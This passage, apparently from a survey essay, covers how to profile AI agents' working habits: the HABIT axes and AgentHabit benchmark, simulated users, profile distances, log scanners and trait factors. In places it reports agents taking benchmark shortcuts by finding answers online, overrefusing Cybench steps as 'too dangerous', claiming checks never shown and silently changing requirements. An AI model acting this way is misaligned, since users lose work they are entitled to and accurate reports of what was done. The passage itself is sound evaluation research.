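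In the remaining 77% of the high-disagreement requests, some responses passed and others failed. Looking for disagreement among models is an easy way to find candidate tasks, but by itself it mostly finds cases in which at least one model seems to have broken a rule. The judges' verdicts are not very reliable either. The judges agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and they often disagreed because they read the same rule differently.

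On the requests with high disagreement across all twelve models, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. The team selected these requests because models differed on them, which raises Voudouris and colleagues' worry about defining a situation by its results. The differences suggest axes worth testing, but they don't show how often a user would encounter them. An evaluator can address the worry about selection by choosing requests with one set of models or runs and then measuring the habits with a new set.

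### Checking that the slack is real

Every method so far can produce a task that only looks open. To check a task, the evaluator should have experts who do the job read several finished outcomes without knowing which agent produced them. For the missing-fact ticket, the outcomes might be a question to the engineer, a working parser with a note about the order, and the same parser without the note. If most of the experts accept the first two and reject the third, then choosing between asking and noting is a matter of style, while guessing without a note is an error, and the evaluator should score the two separately.

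Each expert has to judge every outcome, because counting only their first choices can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half of a panel insists that the model ask and the other half insists that it guess and add a note, each outcome has 50% support. Support would also be 50% if every expert were indifferent and chose by coin toss. But in the first case the experts disagree about a rule, and either outcome could be unacceptable to some users. A single reviewer isn't enough either, given how noisy the judgments of METR's maintainers were.

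The evaluator should also run the agent on fully specified tickets, one for each way of settling the open decision. For the missing fact, one ticket specifies day-first dates and another month-first dates. For the unnamed tool, one requires the standard library and another a named date library. If the agent can complete both versions, it has a choice when the ticket leaves the decision open. But if it can't get the date library to work, it will write its own code every time, and its profile will record a limitation as a preference. For the ticket with conflicting instructions, the controls are two tickets that each contain only one of the instructions.

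The pass rate on these controls should be close to 100%. In the DevOps study, only 67.9% of actions were safe successes when the prompt named the target exactly. Some of those prompts were vague about intent, so they aren't a clean control. But the figure suggests that vagueness about the target wasn't the only source of error. The number of runs also matters, because 20 successes out of 20 are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of about 86%.

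## Defining behaviours and labelling them in a run

Once a task leaves a real choice, someone has to read the runs and record what each agent chose. Suppose two people read the patching agent's run on the date-parser ticket. One calls the agent careful because it mentioned that 03/04/2025 can be read two ways, while the other calls it careless because it never opened a customer's file to find out which reading was right. Both have read the record correctly, but they disagree because "careful" covers at least three habits (looking for evidence, checking the result, and telling the user about a doubt), and an agent can have any one without the others.

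An axis that other people can apply needs a definition of a single behaviour, a set of labels from which each run gets exactly one, a rule for which evidence decides the label, and a condition for "not applicable" (N/A). The table shows these parts for one aspect of carefulness, in wording condensed from HABIT, a set of 23 axes published in *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, September 2026).

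| Part | Initial result check |
|---|---|
| Definition | How the agent visibly checks its first checkable result, before the user gives any material feedback |
| Labels | Tool check; manual check (a comparison or count that the reader can see); claimed but not shown; no visible check |
| Deciding rule | Look at the checks around the first checkable result. Producing the result with a tool doesn't count as checking it. If several labels fit, take the earliest in the list. |
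| Not applicable | The run contains no checkable result |

An agent that edits the parser and then runs the tests gets the label "tool check". If it writes "I verified all formats" but the record contains no such check, it gets the label "claimed but not shown".

The deciding rule matters most in long runs, where an agent may handle several missing facts in different ways. HABIT's axis for missing information has five labels: the agent asks and waits, proceeds while asking, proceeds with a stated assumption, proceeds with an unstated one, or leaves out the part that depends on the missing fact. Under the rule, the reader finds the first missing fact that could change the result and labels the agent's first response to it. Without this rule, two readers could pick different facts and justify different labels for the same run. The drawback is that an agent that silently guesses the first fact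 but asks about the next five still gets the label for an unstated assumption.

The N/A label keeps runs with no gap to ask about from counting as runs in which the agent failed to ask. Song and colleagues tell their judge model not to use N/A for hard cases. The label can still distort a comparison when the agent's own work determines whether it applies. One HABIT axis records whether an agent admits its mistake when it revises after criticism. Runs without such a revision are labelled N/A, so an agent with good first answers will be scored on few runs, mostly its worst ones.

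Labels should also describe what happened without grading it, as the judge is instructed to do, but some HABIT labels still imply a judgement. For example, an agent that "fabricates feasibility" pretends to have met conflicting requirements, which hardly any user would accept as a style of working. A HABIT profile therefore mixes choices and faults, and an evaluator who wants only the choices has to separate them label by label.

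### Starting from a theory or from the runs

Axes can come from an existing theory. Schwartz's theory of basic human values lists ten values, including security, achievement and benevolence, and a judge can rate how strongly a run expresses each. These axes were set before anyone saw the results, so they can't have been fitted to the models, and they have been studied in people for decades. But it is hard to infer specific actions from value scores. A run that scores high for security might include a three-line fix, a question to the engineer, or neither. Song and colleagues make the same criticism of personality traits, since a user can't tell from a high openness score whether an agent will explore alternatives or commit early.

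The other way is to compare several agents' runs on the same task and write down how they differ. Every axis then describes a difference that a reader can find in the runs. But the axes depend on which agents and tasks were compared. If all the agents ran the tests, nobody would think of an axis for running tests. The circularity that Voudouris and colleagues warned about also arises, so an evaluator has to test the axes on new runs.

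HABIT and Act-ONOMY both come from runs. Act-ONOMY, the list in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), covers 46 kinds of agent action. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses those action labels to derive broader traits statistically.

### From 716 candidates to 23 axes

Song and colleagues took their topics from the Anthropic Economic Index, which publishes summaries of what people use Claude for. A language model kept 1,058 of the 2,821 request categories, selecting those that describe open-ended work and dropping those that are mainly software engineering. Clustering reduced these to 86 subdomains in 17 domains. Song and colleagues then wrote one task for each domain, such as ranking three Boston neighbourhoods for someone with a firm rent limit, or planning a fixture list for an eight-team league. Eight models did each task three times, with tools for searching the web,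 running Python, asking the user and submitting an answer. That gave 17 × 8 × 3 = 408 trajectories.

Three of the authors each spent more than 20 hours reading all 408 runs. Three language models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6) also read them, without seeing the names of the models that had produced them. Readers had no target number of axes and were asked to finish all of a task's runs before proposing any. The people proposed 133 axes and the models 583, for a total of 716.

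After duplicates among the human proposals were removed, GPT-5.6 Sol merged the remaining 645 proposals into 29 axes. It compared definitions instead of names, and favoured axes that appeared in several tasks and could be worded without mentioning any task's subject. Three human reviewers then reworded, merged and dropped axes until 23 remained.

Language models supplied most of the proposals, and one of the models under study did most of the merging. The final human review offers some protection, but reviewers who start from 29 finished axes are less likely to notice what was dropped during merging.

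Requiring general wording also has a drawback. It would almost certainly rule out an axis for the size of a code change, because that axis means nothing for a skincare routine. The engineer with the date parser could borrow HABIT's axes for missing information and for checking, but she would have to write her own to distinguish a three-line fix from a rewrite.

### Testing the axes on new tasks

To test whether the axes work beyond the runs they came from, Song and colleagues had the same eight models do 17 new tasks, again three times each. Three judge models labelled the new runs using HABIT, the Schwartz values and Act-ONOMY. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on 16 of the tasks to tell two models' runs apart by their labels, and tested it on the remaining task, where guessing would be right half the time.

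| Measure | HABIT | Schwartz values | Act-ONOMY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs matched to the right model | 92.2% | 72.8% | 87.2% |
| Extra label agreement within a model | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| Evenness of label use (1 is even) | 0.653 | 0.491 | 0.387 |
| Agreement of a judge with itself | 0.851 | 0.650 | 0.830 |
| Agreement between judges | 0.718 | 0.383 | 0.755 |

The agreement figures in the last two rows are corrected for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The second row compares pairs of runs on the same task. Under HABIT, two runs of the same model received the same label 63.9% of the time, compared with 52.5% for two runs of different models. So one label from one run is very weak evidence about which model produced the run, and the classifier reaches 92.2% only by combining all 23 axes.

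The comparison somewhat favours HABIT, which was built by looking for differences among these same eight models, whereas Schwartz was describing people. Testing on new tasks checks whether the axes carry over to other tasks, but not whether they carry over to other models. Act-ONOMY, which also comes from agents' runs, is only five points behind, and its judges agreed slightly more often. I read the result mainly as evidence for starting from runs, and only secondarily as evidence for HABIT's particular axes.

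An even split between labels matters because an axis on which nearly every run gets the same label can't help anyone choose a model. HABIT still has one such axis, on which agents tailored the answer to the user's circumstances in 95.9% of the runs where the question arose, averaged over 14 models in the later benchmark.

### Someone to answer the agent's questions

Evaluators can see whether an agent asks questions before or after its first answer, and how it takes criticism, only if someone replies to it. Real users are expensive and don't behave the same way twice, so evaluators usually simulate them, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues did. Song and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulated user and gave it a private sheet that sorts facts by what the agent must do to get them. The simulated user offers some facts freely, gives others when asked about the topic, and guards others, which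 a sweeping question such as "anything else I should know?" doesn't release. It never reveals some facts, and it leaves certain decisions to the agent because it has no opinion on them. When the agent submits an answer, the simulated user accepts it, asks for a change or gives up, with at most two revisions. Its writing style and manner of complaining follow frequencies the team measured in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

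These rules are meant to prevent a common defect. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who recites a phone number before the agent has asked for it. The leak may not change the agent's task score, but it ruins the run for an axis about asking questions, because the agent no longer has a reason to ask and the judge will record that it didn't.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how far simulated users are from real ones. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, and 31 simulators played the same role. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, people scored 92.7 and the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulators were too cooperative and too alike, and they gave complete information early. When the agent made a mistake, people pushed back, but simulators tended to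 change course without objecting. Better general models were not reliably better at playing users.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing the model that simulated the user moved agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Habits such as asking questions are probably at least as sensitive to this change, because they depend even more directly on what the user says.

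Song and colleagues asked three outside annotators to rate 74 of their simulator's messages for naturalness, fit with the conversation and consistency. The average ratings were between 4.55 and 4.68 out of 5. These ratings are reassuring about individual messages but are weak evidence that the simulated users are realistic as a group. Every message can sound human even if the group complains too rarely or gives in too soon. Only a comparison with people doing the same tasks would reveal that.

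Favouritism is even harder to catch. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) found that a simulated user changed agents' scores and ranks by giving one agent kinder feedback, and that all three evaluation suites it tested missed the favouritism. In AgentHabit, GPT-5.6 Sol played the user for every model, including itself and two close relatives. There is no evidence that it favoured them, and this could be checked by repeating just a tenth of the tasks with another developer's model as the user.

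### Profiles of 18 models

AgentHabit, the benchmark built on HABIT, has 86 further tasks, one for each subdomain. Eighteen models did each task three times, which gave 4,644 trajectories. A judge model, Qwen3.8-27B, read each trajectory without knowing which model had produced it and labelled it on one axis at a time, citing the evidence. It labelled every trajectory three times. The team chose this judge after comparing four candidates' labels with those of three people on 17 trajectories. At least two of the people agreed in 364 of 391 cases, and in those cases the judge chose the same label 83.5% of the time. The people agreed with one another in only about 63% of comparisons, so some of the rubrics still leave room for interpretation.

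The main differences between models were these:

| Behaviour | Where models differed |
|---|---|
| Missing information | Larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions; Qwen and Google models often filled the gap without saying so |
| Conflicting requirements | Larger GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered an alternative; Qwen and especially Google models more often broke or changed a requirement silently |
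| Running code | Claude and Qwen models often did so both before and after the first answer; GPT and Gemma models often not at all |
| Searching the web | Qwen models and Claude Opus 5 searched more than GPT and Gemma models |
| Uncertainty | GPT-5.6 models tended to acknowledge it; Qwen models more often left it out |
| Next steps | Claude models tended to suggest several; Qwen models more often none |

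The behaviours in the first two rows can cost a user money. Song and colleagues give the example of a traveller without a car who books accommodation from an itinerary and only then discovers that the plan assumes driving. The behaviours in the rows on code and searching are closer to matters of taste. One person planning a trip wants three quick suggestions, while another will wait for a researched report.

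Averages over 14 of the models suggest that agents in general behave very differently from what many users would assume. Agents stated an assumption in 35.5% of runs with missing information, and explained the conflict and offered an alternative in 42.8% of runs with conflicting requirements. When they revised after criticism, they explicitly admitted a mistake 22.9% of the time. In 59.6% of runs with a checkable result, they neither showed a check nor claimed to have made one.

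### How far apart two profiles are

It is often useful to reduce the difference between two profiles to one number. Suppose one agent asks the user something before its first answer in 50% of runs, only afterwards in 10%, and never in 40%. For another agent the figures are 20%, 10% and 70%. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k| = \frac{1}{2}\big(|0.5-0.2| + |0.1-0.1| + |0.4-0.7|\big) = 0.30$$

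Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of runs with label $k$ for the two agents. The sum counts every shift twice, once for the label that loses runs and once for the label that gains them, so the formula halves it. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means no label occurs in both agents' runs. In this example, 30 of every 100 of one agent's runs would need a different label to match the other's distribution.

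To compare whole profiles, Song and colleagues average $d$ over the 23 axes and subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity. The mean similarity was 0.80 across all 91 pairs of the 14 models. Within families, it was 0.93 for GPT-5.6 and 0.91 for both Qwen and Gemma. The Claude models averaged 0.77, which is below the mean for all pairs, and Opus and Haiku were especially dissimilar. A company that switches from a large Claude model to a cheaper one to save money therefore can't assume that the new model will behave the same way.

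An average over axes can hide which axes two models differ on. On the 17 held-out tasks, with N/A kept as a label, Claude Opus 5 and Gemma 4 12B were 0.40 apart overall, but 0.67 apart on checking the first result and 0.14 apart on using decorative symbols. The measure also treats labels as unordered, so going from no web searches to one counts as much as going from none to twenty. It also gives every axis the same weight, which no real user would do. To choose a model, I'd look at the distances on the three or four axes that matter to the job and ignore the total.

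A test of stability gives some idea of how big a distance has to be before it means anything. Song and colleagues drew a random subset of tasks, built each model's profile from it, and looked for the nearest profile among those built from the remaining tasks. They repeated this 1,000 times for each subset size.

| Tasks in the subset | Nearest profile was the same model | Nearest profile was the same family | Mean distance from a model to itself |
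|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.2% | 63.8% | 0.394 |
| 9 (10%) | 80.2% | 98.9% | 0.146 |
| 43 (50%) | 89.9% | 100% | 0.089 |

The habits carry over from some tasks to others, since nine tasks are usually enough to identify the model. The last column measures the noise. Two profiles of the same model, each from half of the tasks, were 0.089 apart on average, while different GPT-5.6 models were 0.067 apart over the full set. The two distances aren't quite comparable, because the GPT-5.6 models all did the same tasks and the two halves contained different ones. But they may explain why every wrong match at 50% was to another model in the right family. A gap of a few hundredths between two models' profiles is too small to base a purchase on.

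If two axes measured the same thing, the total would count one difference twice. Song and colleagues checked all 253 pairs of axes. By the usual conventions, 53 pairs had a medium or large association, but on average knowing a run's label on one axis removed only 3.4% of the uncertainty about its label on another. In the largest exception, knowing the number of web searches removed 67% of the uncertainty about when they happened. This is unsurprising, since an agent that never searches has no timing to record.

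This result concerns single runs, and behaviours may be more strongly correlated across models than across runs. The models that leave assumptions unstated are largely the same ones that change requirements without saying so. Someone comparing models may therefore learn fewer than 23 separate facts about each, though 14 models are too few to tell how many.

### Quicker schemes

All of this takes thousands of runs, but there are several ways to get a profile with less effort. The easiest is to ask the models to describe their own habits, but in AgentHabit their answers matched what they most often did on only about half of the axes. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, avoid new runs by calculating the probability each model assigns to the actions in a shared set of recorded runs. They use these probabilities to map 100 models by similarity. The evaluator still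 has to find out what similar models have in common, because an agent's position on the map doesn't show, for example, whether it asks questions.

In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 21 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 score each answer against a rubric. They rescaled the scores from 0 to 1 and gave each model a radar chart and a personality type modelled on the Myers-Briggs test. The scheme is quick to run and the charts are easy to read, but the scores mix ability with habit. One prompt asks whether an iron ball or a feather lands first in a vacuum if gravity is twice as strong, which tests physics. Another asks for help planning a drone flight across a flat Earth, which comes closer to testing habit because it shows whether the model goes along with a false premise.

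A score from 0 to 1 suits the flat-Earth prompt, where one end is plainly better, but not the choice between asking before an answer and asking after it, where neither end is better and a middling score could mean several things. Scores for resistance to false premises ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B to 0.25 for Grok 4, but this evidence is weak because the scores come from a handful of prompts and Claude Opus 4.1 graded its own answers.

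The personality types barely help a buyer tell the models apart, since 16 of the 18 were either "Inspectors" or "Executives". Pei and colleagues suggest this is because training rewards clear and decisive answers, but a single judge applying categories made for people could also have produced the pattern.

### Telling models apart and choosing between them

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that a trait can distinguish models without being useful. Its system compares two models' answers to the same prompts. GPT-4o reads batches of answer pairs and proposes traits on which they differ, each with a low and a high end, such as formal to friendly. Two judge models then decide which answer in each pair ranks higher on the trait. They see every pair in both orders, and the system treats a verdict that depends on the order as a tie. The system discards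 traits on which the judges barely agree or the models barely differ, then looks for new traits in the pairs that the existing ones failed to sort.

Dunlap and colleagues set three criteria for a trait: judges agree on it, it separates the models, and it helps predict which answer users prefer. They give the example of frequent use of the letter "e", which could separate models but be worthless to users. They tested their system, which searches for traits that separate the models, on real users' votes between Llama 3 70B and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. The traits it found identified the model 80% of the time and predicted the user's preference 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A fixed list of ten common traits identified the model 72% of the time but predicted preferences about as well.

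Even the traits that predicted preferences might not have caused them. For instance, an accurate answer may also seem more engaging. Running the system again can also turn up different traits. Whether users liked a trait depended on the task. They tended to favour humour and emotional expression in writing tasks but rate them lower in science and coding, where rigorous argument mattered more.

Song and colleagues cite VibeCheck for the first two criteria and apply both, but they don't test the third. Their 92.2% result therefore shows that HABIT's labels carry information about which model did the work, but not that users who choose by those labels are happier or get better results. Some of that information may distinguish models without mattering to users, as in the letter-"e" example. Decorative symbols help to identify a model, but one line in the system prompt almost completely changes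 their use in the two Gemma models the team tried.

VibeCheck's third criterion isn't quite suited to measuring fit either, because it looks for preferences that users share. If users split evenly over whether an agent should ask before it starts, their combined votes would look like indifference, as would those of an evenly divided panel of experts. A better test would first record what each user wants from the job, then show that user runs with different labels while keeping the labels hidden. For the date parser, the engineer with tonight's release and the one who has wanted a new parser for two years would each see two runs, one a patch with a note and the other a silent rewrite. The test would check whether their choices differ as their profiles predict.

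## Building profiles from the logs of existing benchmarks

AgentHabit required 4,644 new runs, but benchmark teams have already recorded hundreds of thousands of agent runs, and many of these teams publish the logs as well as the scores. A log is a stored trajectory with details such as the model's name, the time and the result. Researchers can build behavioural profiles from these logs, provided the habit in question had a chance to appear in them.

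### What the scores alone reveal

Scores are the easiest part of the logs to get, but they contain very little information about a model's habits. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looks for patterns in a large table of models' benchmark scores. It kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated the missing scores from similar cases. It then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variation among models as possible.

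The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and of similar size, so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. Epoch calls this component general capability. The second component was only borderline significant when compared with components from random data, and the rest looked like noise.

The second component gives positive weight to office work, operating a desktop and playing the factory game Factorio, and negative weight to vision tests and very hard mathematics. The analyst showed the weights to a colleague, who said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, from versions of Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

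Epoch computed "Claudiness" entirely from benchmark scores, although the name suggests a personality. It shows what some models are relatively good at after allowing for their general capability, and Epoch thinks it reflects Anthropic's investment in coding agents. It can't show whether a Claude model asks for clarification before it guesses. The patching agent and the rewriting agent would have the same values on both components because they get the same scores. Filling in missing scores could also have made related models look more alike than they are.

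### What a log contains

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) notes that logs often hold token counts and error codes as well as the trajectory. For the date parser, the log would show which files the patching agent opened, whether it ran the tests, the three lines it changed and its closing note about 03/04/2025.

The main obstacle is the volume of the logs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks, with more than 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 115,000 per run. Its team used a language model to help analyse the logs of four benchmarks and found behaviour that success rates don't show. Many agents took shortcuts, such as finding a task's answer on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of working it out. Agents also made mistakes that would be catastrophic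 in a real product, such as paying for flights with the wrong credit card.

Differences in log format are a smaller obstacle. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* used logs from 21 sources and converted them all to the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format, in which each step holds one call to the model (its reasoning, message and tool calls) and the observations that came back. It also merged the different names that sources used for the same model. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), avoids much of this work by storing its logs in a uniform structure.

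Two tools help people read logs. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, which UK AISI helped to build, accepts logs from Inspect and several other systems, including Claude Code. It runs scanners, which are automatic checks for a pattern, over thousands of logs and compares their output with human labels. Docent, which the leaderboard team used, is made by the research lab Transluce. It searches and clusters logs, and helps users turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a rubric for a judge model. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes how to combine these functions by applying a rubric to each log separately and then grouping the results, for instance by the cause of a failure.

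With both tools, the evaluator must still decide what counts as the behaviour. Either tool could quickly find every closing message that mentions a date, but the evaluator has to define how a warning about 03/04/2025 differs from a remark that the parser now handles dates.

### Building and checking a scanner

Dubois and colleagues use Cybench as their example, a set of cybersecurity challenges on which a model had scored lower than they expected. They read a few logs and found agents declining steps as "too dangerous". A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught some of these cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. So they wrote a rubric for a judge model to assign one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (the agent avoids the task without saying so) and persistent refusal. In early trials the judge sometimes carried on with the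 cybersecurity task instead of grading the log, so they had to make its instructions clearer.

They recommend asking the judge to explain its decision before giving a label and to cite the passage it relies on. To validate a scanner, people should label a sample of logs from every category, including logs where the scanner found nothing.

Checking the logs without a detection matters a great deal when the behaviour is rare. Suppose agents report a doubtful date in 5% of logs. A scanner catches 90% of those reports, but it also flags 5% of the logs that contain no report. In total it flags

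$$0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0925$$

or 9.25% of logs, which is nearly twice the true rate. If human labels reveal both error rates, the evaluator can recover the true rate $p$:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.0925 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.05$$

Here $q$ is the share of logs that the scanner flags, $s$ is the share of real cases it catches, and $f$ is the share of other logs it flags by mistake. The error rates may differ between models, for example if expressions of doubt are plainer in one model's logs than in another's. The sample for human labelling should therefore include logs from every model in the comparison.

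### Act-ONOMY's shared vocabulary

Writing a new scanner for every habit is slow, and teams that define habits differently can't compare their results. Act-ONOMY, the list of labels in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, is meant to solve both problems. It divides ten broad actions into 46 kinds of action, and those into 120 finer categories. The ten broad actions are grounding (exchanging information with users, tools or surroundings), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory.

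The list draws on agents' runs only indirectly, through research papers. A language model extracted sentences about agents' behaviour from the papers and suggested categories for them, and six of the authors reviewed both. The final list uses 565 sentences from 20 papers and takes a theory of agent design as its starting point. Papers often describe what a designer wants an agent to do, so the list may omit small habits that appear only in logs, as the authors acknowledge.

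An accompanying tool applies the list to new logs. It divides a log into turns, picks out the phrases that indicate a behaviour, and labels each phrase at all three levels. It then counts the labels and summarises each phase of the run. It includes the quote that supports each label so that readers can check it.

In one log, an agent editing Django, a web framework, wrote that testing its change would be prudent, noted that it couldn't run a Django server, and submitted the change anyway. The task remained unsolved. In a further 32 logs, agents recognised a similar limit on testing but submitted anyway in 4 of 16 unsolved tasks and 1 of 16 solved ones. These numbers are too small to show that this behaviour is more common in unsolved tasks, but anyone reviewing an agent's work would still want to know about it.

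HyperAgent and SWE-agent both repair software, but "executing" made up 17.3% of HyperAgent's labels and 29.5% of SWE-agent's. This comparison is between whole systems that organise their work differently, and the sampled issues also differed, so it doesn't show how the underlying models would differ in the same harness.

People can apply the ten broad actions reliably, but not the finer categories. When two people labelled 90 quotes, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.81 for the broad actions, 0.44 for the middle level and 0.27 for the finest. At the finest level, three language models agreed with one another at 0.65 to 0.68 overall, but each agreed with a person at only 0.27 to 0.33. Judge models may interpret a category the same way as one another but differently from people, so their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right.

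This is a serious drawback for evaluating fit, because asking the user for clarification is one of the 120 most detailed categories. It falls under grounding, one of the ten broad actions, which also includes browsing a website, running code and messaging another agent. An agent that often asks for clarification and one that often browses could therefore get the same grounding score.

### From 345,667 logs to 318 features

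UK AISI researchers have also studied logs for signs of consistent behaviour. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* proposes looking for attributes of a model's activity that stay the same across many contexts. A-B-D (Agent Behavioral-Data), the method in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, does this at scale, using Act-ONOMY's ten broad actions. Its team collected every log they could from 21 benchmarks, then narrowed the set in stages.

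| Stage | Logs remaining |
|---|---|
| Collected | 345,667 |
| After removing unsuitable models, incomplete records and very short runs | 213,796 |
| After keeping groups of at least 10 logs, and models with at least two kinds of task | 179,747 |
| After taking at most 30 logs per combination of model, task and harness | 27,803 |

The final sample covers 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses. The limit of 30 kept labelling costs down. The team balanced successful and failed runs where they could.

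The study excluded about 43,000 logs that had fewer than five events or fewer than five steps to label. This filter makes sense for studying how actions follow one another, but it could remove some of the best evidence about asking questions, because an agent that reads a ticket, asks a question and stops because nobody replies leaves a very short log.

The team then used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to pick out up to three short quotes from each of the 947,383 steps in the sample and give each quote an Act-ONOMY label. From these labels, the team computed 211 features for each log, describing how often each action occurs, which actions share a step, which follow which, and when in the run they occur. After removing code, file paths and similar text, the team computed another 107 features of the wording with LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns,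 politeness and certainty.

### Separating the model from its surroundings

A log full of planning may come from a model that likes to plan or from a harness that tells every model to plan. To separate the two, the team fitted a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression, to each feature:

$$y = \mu + T_{\text{task}} + H_{\text{harness}} + M_{\text{model}} + e$$

Here $y$ is the feature's value in one log and $\mu$ is a baseline. $T$, $H$ and $M$ are the effects of the log's task, harness and AI model, and $e$ is whatever remains. "Mixed" means the equation estimates a separate fixed value for each task and harness but treats the AI models' effects as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero.

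The equation has to include the AI model's effect, $M$, even though the team only wants to remove the other two effects. If most logs from one harness come from a model that plans a lot, a regression without $M$ would attribute the planning to the harness, and the adjustment would then remove it from the model's profile.

The adjusted value is

$$y^{\text{adj}} = y - \big(\hat T_{\text{task}} + \hat H_{\text{harness}}\big) + \bar{c}$$

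where the hats mark estimates and $\bar{c}$ is the average combined effect of task and harness over all logs. Adding it back preserves the feature's overall average. Suppose planning accounts for 40% of the labels in a log. If the task adds 5 percentage points, the harness adds 15 and $\bar{c}$ is 8, the adjusted share is 40 − 20 + 8 = 28%.

The equation assumes that a harness affects every model equally. If an instruction to plan doubles one model's planning but doesn't change another's, subtracting the same amount from both leaves some of the instruction's influence in their profiles. The team dropped harnesses that had run only one model, because there was no way to separate the model's effect from the harness's.

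### Three tests for a trait

A feature had to pass three tests to count as a trait. The stability test asks whether a model behaves similarly across different runs of the same kind of task. The team randomly split each model's logs for a task into two halves and took the feature's mean in each. They then calculated the correlation $r$ between the two sets of means across all combinations of model and task. Each half contains only half of the data, so this correlation understates the reliability of the full set. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that:

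$$\rho_{\text{stab}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

A correlation of 0.6 becomes 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, which passes the 0.70 threshold. Any correlation above about 0.54 is enough. Of the 318 features, 179 passed.

The consistency test checks whether differences between models carry over from one kind of task to another. For each pair of tasks with at least four models in common, the team correlated the models' averages for a feature on one task with their averages on the other. A feature passed if the mean of these correlations was at least 0.30, and 118 of the 179 features did. The threshold comes from Mischel's work on people, in which correlations of behaviour across situations rarely exceeded 0.30. It is a low threshold, because with a correlation of 0.30, a model's average on one task predicts only 9% of the variation in averages on another.

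The discrimination test asks how much of a feature's variation lies between models and how much lies between logs of the same model. The measure is the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If the variance between models is 2 and the variance within them is 14, the ICC is 2/16 = 0.125, which passes the threshold of 0.10. Seven-eighths of the variation is among logs of the same model, so a single log is a poor guide to the model's habits. Averaging 30 logs reduces the within-model variance to 14/30, so the reliability of the mean is 2/(2 + 14/30), or about 0.81.

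The 79 features that passed all three tests include 48 of the 107 wording features but only 31 of the 211 action features. Models' phrasing was thus more consistently distinctive than the order and frequency of their actions, although many of the action features concern combinations that are probably rare. The share of labels for evaluating, the feature closest to a habit of checking one's work, didn't pass all three tests.

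### The six factors

Many of the surviving features overlap. For instance, a model that plans often early in a run probably plans often later too. The team therefore used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among features, and found two factors for actions and four for wording. The last two columns of the table show how each factor correlates, across models, with task success and with release date.

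| Factor | What raises the score | Among the highest | Among the lowest | Success | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Stating the next move at most steps | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Deliberate | Analysing each observation before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Talkative | Full sentences with articles and pronouns | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex | 0.00 | −0.36 |
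| Responsible | "We", "you", "please", "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.7 Plus | −0.31 | −0.68 |
| Energetic | First-person narration, cheerful interjections | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | −0.20 | −0.53 |
| Absolutist | "Not", "never", "all", "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, MiniMax M2.1 | −0.11 | −0.06 |

The factors were almost unrelated to how the models described themselves on a Big Five personality questionnaire.

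A correlation of 0.38 doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that planfulness "directly aids task success", because newer models plan more and also generally succeed more. If release date had a correlation of 0.6 with success (an invented figure), controlling for it would reduce the correlation between planning and success from 0.38 to about 0.18. The success figures are also raw averages, so they depend partly on which benchmarks each model was run on.

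The strongest result in the table is that newer models use less of the wording that counts as "responsible". The team suspects that training for tool use rewards terse, plan-driven text over a conversational style. This explanation is plausible, but the data include no test of it.

### What the names measure

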